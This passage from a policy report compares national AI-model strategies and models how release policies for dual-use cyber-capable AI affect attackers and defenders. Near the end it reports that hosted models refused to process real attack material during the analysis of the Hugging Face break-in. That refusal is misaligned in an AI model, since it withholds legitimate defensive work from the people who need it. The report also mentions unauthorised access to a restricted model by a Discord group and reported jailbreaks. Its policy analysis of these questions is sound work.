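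The government nevertheless eliminated Motif that month. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, experts' judgments for 35 and users' ratings for 25. The remaining teams, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, had scored 37, 35 and 31 on the index. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Eliminating Motif left the best remaining team at 59% of the leader's score, though it can be sensible to prefer a useful model to one that does well on tests.

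The government has since planned a separate frontier project while continuing the competition. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials acknowledged Claude Mythos had changed the standard they were trying to meet. A professor at Korea University asked why anyone would use the competition's winner if the new project produced something better. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and start the frontier project in March.

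According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 3.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion is for training data. Companies must match the government's investment. The hardware budget works out to about $290,000 per chip, so it probably covers much more than the chips. Nam describes the goal as competing with leading Chinese open models, but the country's president spoke of "world-leading performance" in his budget speech of 2 November, as quoted in The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. Parliament still had to approve the money. Competing with Chinese open models fits the budget better, since the project would have a tenth as many chips as a typical frontier cluster, though newer ones.

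#### France

Mistral is the best evidence that a country can do well without a frontier-sized cluster. It used 3,800 chips, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026), less than 4% of the number in such a cluster. In August the leading European models had scored below every model in the Korean competition, so Mistral's Large 4 would be a major advance if outside tests confirm the company's claims. Early results were mixed, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Large 4 trailed GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 on a software-engineering test, but on legal work it beat K3 and scored three times as high as Astra.

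Mistral Large 4 is hard to cut off because its weights are published, as a Mistral vice-president pointed out. The model card shows it running on eight chips, so many organisations could host it. However, news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral, so a local cloud company that wanted to run it for hospitals would probably have to negotiate first. Mistral's independence is also limited, as it trains on American chips and Samsung led its last funding round.

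#### Britain and India

Britain and India are not trying to match the frontier. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain is investing in the ability to run, test and adapt models, while India is aiming for useful services in its own languages. An index of reasoning and coding ability is little help in judging whether a Tamil-speaking patient understands a clinic's chatbot.

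### Building on foreign weights

Most countries with national models fine-tune someone else's open-weight model. For only a few million dollars, they start close to the level of the best public model and add local data. Governments disagree about whether the result counts as national.

In January 2026, South Korean officials removed Naver Cloud from the country's competition to build a homegrown AI model because its entry used ready-made encoders, components that convert images and sound into a form the model can process. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* identifies the supplier as Alibaba. Naver had met the performance criteria and declined to enter again, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). In *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy*, Yoo asks what "sovereign" can mean when nobody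 builds an important AI system in isolation.

The Korean rule makes sense if officials want domestic engineers to learn how to build every part, or if they fear hidden faults in foreign components. It does little to prevent a cut-off, because Alibaba cannot recall weights that Naver already has. Korea's teams depend much more on Nvidia chips, which the US government could stop Nvidia from shipping. Upstage's work with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, addresses that dependence more directly, though Upstage still needs other chips to train its models.

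Other national programmes have the same weakness. In a CNAS index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A country that leaves an American cloud service for its own data centre may still depend on American chips.

Foreign open weights can also become harder to get. Beijing could withhold future models, and Washington could press its allies to avoid Chinese ones, which would give Washington influence over both a country's main supply and its backup. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights and keep enough computing power to run them.

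### A layered strategy and the objections to it

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection in place of one expensive national model. A government would

1. negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models,
2. build domestic computing to run models for essential services,
3. keep open-weight models as a fallback,
4. share larger facilities with neighbouring countries,
5. train people and give them reasons to stay, and
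6. continue to spend on basic cybersecurity.

An electricity company, for example, would use two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model on domestic servers as a fallback. It would regularly switch its work to the fallback to check that it works. If a government withdrew one of the hosted models, the company would get worse answers but keep the service. Security rules in many allied countries would make it hard to use suppliers from both the United States and China, so the domestic fallback is the more practical part of this advice.

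The last layer, basic security, is the cheapest. Most successful intrusions still exploit unpatched systems, weak passwords and exposed services. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor country would almost certainly get more protection by spending money on these problems than on training a model.

They consider three objections. The first is that export controls on AI may be futile because open-weight models spread, as encryption software did in the 1990s. They reply that a control can fail slowly, and a country locked out for months during rapid progress still suffers. The second is that AI's cyber abilities may stop improving, which would keep older models adequate for longer. They would welcome this but would not plan on it, because the best models completed almost six times as many steps of a simulated attack as their predecessors had eighteen months earlier. The third is that the June order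 may have been an exception. They reply that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried once, and point to the American review of new models as a sign of a pattern.

The last reply is the least certain, because it is based on a few months of American policy. But the layered strategy does not depend on it, because a domestic fallback is also useful when a supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or retires an old model.

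The strategy is weakest in cyber defence. A model behind the frontier can sort alerts, review code and rank patches by urgency, but it may miss flaws that an attacker's better model finds. Running it on domestic servers doesn't close that gap, so governments still have to negotiate for access to the best models.

### Australia's case against a national model

The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, argued after the June order that Australia should not try to build a frontier model, because training one will soon cost over $1 billion and Australia has few advantages in doing so. It said that France, South Korea, Japan, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models. It also warned that a second-best model used for national security can miss a piece of malware.

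The centre would spend the money on critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data, and use diplomacy to obtain priority access for trusted allies. Australia had waited two months for Mythos Preview. The centre also wants independent experts to examine reported jailbreaks, with help from Australia's new AI Safety Institute, so that the US government blocks models only on verifiable evidence.

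Motif 3 and Mistral Large 4, both released after the centre made this argument, show that a smaller country can approach the best open-weight models. Neither has caught up with the American frontier, so the centre's main comparison still holds. But its alternative has a serious weakness, because an ally cannot enforce priority access in an emergency.

### Sharing the cost

Several writers want countries to pool their resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful choice. In February, before the June order, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposed that a group including the EU, Australia, Canada, India and Japan share the costs of frontier development. The group would also pursue other approaches, such as AI for robots, in case current methods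 stop improving.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests a smaller group of India, France and Japan, and cites Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as examples. Europe's Galileo satellite network is another precedent. European governments, though American allies, paid for it because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis.

These examples show that allies can finance expensive technology together, but an aircraft design or a satellite network stays useful for much longer than an AI model. Suppose that four countries can each afford a quarter of a frontier run today, so together they can pay for a whole one. If costs double every year and their budgets stay fixed, in two years their combined budgets will cover only a quarter of a run. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, this will take only 13 months. A pooled project would need a budget that keeps rising, which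 is harder to obtain from several parliaments than from one.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht sets out what a serious joint attempt to build frontier AI would involve. He expects the United States to resist and to tempt members away with data centres or exemptions from export controls. Britain, Japan and South Korea have much to contribute, but they rely on American security guarantees and might not stay. He therefore starts with the EU, Canada and Australia, and wants members to commit most of their money, talent and computing in a way they cannot easily reverse. Leicht still thinks access agreements and economic leverage are the better option for now. He would choose the joint project if frontier AI decided who has power and Washington could not be trusted to share it.

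His preference for leverage also has critics. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, a response to a later essay of his, Caffarra (2026) argues that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen Europe's dependence. This is a real danger if Europe offers data and factories in return for a promise. Leverage lasts longer when the other side continuously needs what a country supplies. South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix, for example, are two of the world's three largest makers of memory chips, and those chips may protect the country's access better than a model 16 points behind the leader. Winter-Levy similarly finds that controlling a supply-chain bottleneck is valuable in almost every future.

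### When a national model is worth the money

Suppose a country adapts existing models instead of training its own. A rough budget would include $300 million for domestic servers, which is near the top of Woodward and Rogoyski's range. Mid-range estimates for the rest would add $50 million a year for five years of evaluation and skills, and $5 million for each of five adapted models. The total is $575 million, about a sixth of what South Korea proposes to spend on its frontier project. For most countries, this cheaper package gives more protection than training a frontier model, because it keeps hospitals, ministries and utilities running with models that already exist.

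Training a model is a reasonable choice for a country that has capable laboratories, enough electricity and a budget that can grow for years. The country should aim to stay about a year behind the leaders, and it needs secure supplies of chips and servers at home to run the model. France and South Korea meet more of these conditions than Australia does. A domestic model becomes much more valuable if foreign open weights become unavailable, because a country cannot learn to train one in the weeks after a ban.

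For tasks that need the very best model, such as finding unknown flaws in a power grid's software, guaranteed access is worth more than either option if the guarantee clearly limits emergency withdrawal. A country with a working fallback is also in a stronger position to negotiate such a guarantee, because it can refuse bad terms.

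## Whom a restriction delays: a model of four release policies

The open-weight models that would keep a ministry running after a cut-off also give attackers a way around a restriction. Commey models mathematically how soon each group can find such a substitute. Commey discloses using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude to help develop the paper and its code, but the main formulas are short enough to check by hand.

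### Four policies and three groups

A laboratory has already trained a model that is useful for both attack and defence. It can choose one of four policies.

| Policy | Who gets the model |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Approved or monitored users of a hosted model, which the provider can withdraw |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders at once; everyone after a fixed time, as open weights |
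| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone at once, with default protections that a skilled user can remove |
| Open weights with few restrictions | Everyone at once, with almost no default protections |

The choice of release policy affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have other ways to get a similar model. Opportunistic attackers don't, but many more of them appear when a capable model is free and easy to use. Distributed defenders, the many maintainers and organisations that protect their own software, also look for substitutes, but usually with less money and only by legal means.

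While the model is restricted, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate. Commey sets the adversaries' rate at 0.95, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years (1/0.95). The defenders' rate is 0.70, which gives an average wait of about 1.43 years. Both rates are illustrative and do not come from data. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

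### What release adds for each group

With a constant rate, the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−rate × *t*). In the basic model, releasing the weights gives everyone access immediately, so what release adds is exactly this missing chance:

added access = exp(−rate × *t*).

After one year, release adds 39% of the capability for adversaries (exp(−0.95)) and 50% for defenders (exp(−0.70)). Defenders, the slower group, gain more because fewer of them would have found a substitute anyway. Opportunistic attackers find substitutes at a rate close to zero, so they gain almost 100%.

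Commey also compares how much time each group spends with access, counting later years for less. With the paper's discount rate of 0.35 a year, a group under restriction gets this share of the greatest possible access time:

rate ÷ (rate + 0.35).

The share is 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders. It always rises with the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so a restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. If the rates were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, the restriction would favour defenders, and after a year release would add 82% for adversaries but only 22% for defenders.

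These percentages assume that the model is equally useful to both sides. The paper's baseline sets the model's direct usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Multiplying the percentages by these values gives nearly equal gains after one year, 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Over any period shorter than about seven months, adversaries gain more. An official worried about the next few months and one planning for two years could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

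### Why faster adversaries do not settle the question

Release may do more harm than good even if it helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because it also equips opportunistic attackers. Commey also adds a one-time penalty for irreversible losses to both open-weight policies.

The baseline assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defence. The paper also credits open weights with wider benefits and with letting more maintainers protect code that a few selected companies would never examine.

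In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, all these effects combine into a threshold rate. Controlled access is better than release unless adversaries find substitutes faster than that rate. The paper gives a formula for the threshold but no worked value. If one unit of capability does as much harm in an adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's, the baseline values give a threshold of about 0.39 a year for open weights with safeguards. Release would then be better if adversaries needed less than about 2.6 years on average to find a substitute.

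The result is very sensitive to the harm from casual misuse. If that harm rises from 0.62 to 1.40 on the paper's scale, the threshold rises to about 1.15, and release is better only if adversaries need less than about ten months. At the baseline rate of 0.95, this increase changes the better policy from release to control, even though the assumptions about sophisticated adversaries stay the same.

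A threshold does not always exist. If casual misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, control is better no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes, and if the benefits of openness are large enough, release is always better.

### The chance that a defender-first window works

A defender-first window gives the selected defenders an exclusive head start only if they deploy working protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, *s* the adversaries' substitution rate and *t* the length of the window in years.

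The chance that at least one side finishes within the window is 1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*). Whenever the first finish comes, the chance that it is the defenders' is *m*/(*m* + *s*). Multiplying the two gives the chance of success:

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*)).

The table uses *s* = 0.95.

| Defenders' rate *m* (average time to deploy) | 13 days | 3 months | 1 year | No time limit |
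|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (3 months) | 13% | 57% | 80% | 81% |
| 2.5 (about 5 months) | 8% | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 (1 year) | 3% | 20% | 44% | 51% |

The value *m* = 4 is an illustrative assumption. It is at the top of the main range that Commey tests, and the paper's baseline is 2.5. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival model, cites an industry average of about 63 days for software companies to fix a known vulnerability. An average of three months would leave four weeks to find the flaw before fixing it, so *m* = 4 is optimistic but possible.

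Selected partners had GPT-5.6 for thirteen days before the public did. On these assumptions, the chance that a typical partner gained an exclusive head start was at most about one in eight. GPT-5.6 then went on sale as a hosted service with safeguards, which helped attackers less than the modelled open-weight release would have.

If adversaries find substitutes quickly, lengthening the window achieves little. With *s* = 4 and *m* = 0.5, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and no window can succeed more than one time in nine. Money for testing and installing patches would help more, because it raises *m*.

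### A rival model that favours longer windows

Landolt and colleagues describe a weekly race over each software flaw. Defenders must find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only need to find it and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is public. Because defenders have more steps to complete, giving both sides a better model does not help defenders much. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the simulation rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' welfare barely changed.

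Giving only defenders access to Mythos Preview for a time lowered the frequency to 0.27. The best length for this defenders-only window was 24 weeks in a case with two flaws. When the researchers varied their estimates of what the models could do, a window of some length was the best policy in 80 to 95% of trials, depending on which model was new.

Those estimates came from five expert personas, all played by GPT-5.1. The length of the best window also depends on a cost of delay that the researchers chose because no public data existed. More importantly, attackers in the rival model cannot get a comparable AI model until the window ends. If adversaries find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95 per year, there is a 35% chance that they will have one within 168 days. The rival model is good evidence that equal access can favour attackers, but it probably overstates how long private access would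 last.

### What the parameter scans found

The full version of Commey's model makes large gaps between attackers and defenders disproportionately harmful. Since the true values are unknown, the paper calculates the best policy for 2,048 combinations of inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges. In an earlier version, which varied eleven inputs, the main ranges gave these results:

- open weights with safeguards won 43.8% of cases,
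- a defender-first window won 32.1%,
- controlled access won 15.9%, and
- open weights with few restrictions won 8.2%.

A policy that wins 44% of the combinations does not have a 44% chance of being right, because nobody knows which combinations resemble the real world. Each policy's share of wins also changes considerably when the ranges do.

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
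|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 6% | 16% | 30% |
| Defender-first window or open weights with safeguards | 93% | 76% | 53% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 0.6% | 8% | 17% |

Wide ranges include more extreme cases, such as very high or very low misuse, which favour the strictest and loosest policies. An analyst could make controlled access look five times as attractive just by choosing wider ranges. Commey later repeated the exercise with thirteen inputs, including the size of the benefits of openness, and again found that the shares depended strongly on the ranges.

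The changes in share within the main ranges are more informative. Controlled access won 0.8% of the quarter of cases with the least casual misuse and 38.4% of the quarter with the most. Its share fell from 25.7% in the quarter with the slowest adversaries to 11.4% in the quarter with the fastest. Casual misuse therefore affected the case for control more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries did, although policy debates often focus on the latter.

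With the baseline values, the earlier version ranked a defender-first window of 1.72 years slightly ahead of immediate open weights with safeguards. That is surprisingly long, because by then there is an 80% chance that adversaries have found a substitute. The later months give defenders little advantage over sophisticated adversaries, but they are still worthwhile in the model because they postpone casual misuse and the irreversible harms of publication.

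### When one open-weight release reaches everybody

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently of each other, but a single open-weight release such as Kimi K3 can give both a substitute on the same day.

Suppose that the rates stay at 0.95 and 0.70 but defenders' only route is a rival's open-weight release. Adversaries get the same release and also have private routes, such as theft, that add 0.25 a year. After one year of restriction, the possible situations have these chances:

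| Who has a substitute | Independent arrivals | Shared release |
|---|---|---|
| Only adversaries | 30% | 11% |
| Only defenders | 19% | 0% |
| Both | 31% | 50% |
| Neither | 19% | 39% |

Each group's chance of having a substitute is the same in both columns, so release still adds 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. The threshold in the simplified version does not change either. But the most dangerous situation, in which only adversaries have the capability, becomes much less likely. Because the full model penalizes large gaps heavily, it therefore makes controlled access look worse than it would be if most substitutes came from shared releases.

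A shared release also weakens an argument for control, because it gives casual attackers the capability. The model leaves this effect out and keeps casual misuse under controlled access at 4% of its level under unrestricted release, however many rival models come out. If rival releases arrive at a rate of 0.70 a year, there is a 50% chance that casual attackers will have the capability within a year. Releasing the laboratory's own model would then raise their chance of having it by only about 50 percentage points instead of nearly 100, so its marginal risk would be lower. Whether control gains or loses overall depends on how harmful casual misuse is compared with a period in which only adversaries have the capability.

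A defender-first window would also stop providing an exclusive head start once a rival open-weight model was public, after four to seven months if UK AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag holds. If adversaries had no other route, the chance of success before the rival release would be 1 − exp(−*mt*), or 74% after four months with *m* = 4. Commey cautions, however, that the gap between release dates is not the same as the time a particular group needs to obtain and use a substitute.

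### Partial substitutes, leaks and hurried attackers

The model treats access as all or nothing, but a substitute can be good enough for one task and useless for another. Going by its test results, K3 might be enough for a criminal group that needs help finding its way through a weak network, but might not be for one that needs finished exploits. A reviewer should therefore estimate a separate rate for each dangerous task.

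The formula for the defender-first window also leaves out leaks from the selected recipients. The Discord group that reportedly got into Mythos Preview had been using it since the day it was announced, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg. The window therefore gave defenders no head start over those users, who reportedly wanted to experiment rather than attack anyone.

A leak rate adds to *s*. If a laboratory admits 200 organisations and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking the model to capable adversaries, together they add a rate of about 2 a year. This cuts the chance of success for a three-month window with *m* = 4 from 57% to 47%. Admitting more organisations also protects more software, but the formula does not include that benefit because it describes a single typical defender.

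Adversaries may also react to the defenders' work. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search for flaws in the bank's software. The attacker hurries when it expects the bank to repair the flaws soon. In Commey's terms, a higher *m* could then raise *s*, so faster patching would improve the odds by less than the table suggests. Gans finds that, because of this reaction, extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents, so making the bank fully liable for harm is not always best.

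Open weights do not protect anyone until defenders can use them. When Commey adds a delay between publication and effective use, release becomes less attractive if defenders take longer than adversaries to use the model effectively. Restrictions on hosted models can also delay defenders. During the analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, hosted models refused to process the real attack material, and the company finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is Hugging Face's own account, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work or how long defenders wait for an exception. Providers could collect both figures from their own records, which would help to estimate the defenders' rates.
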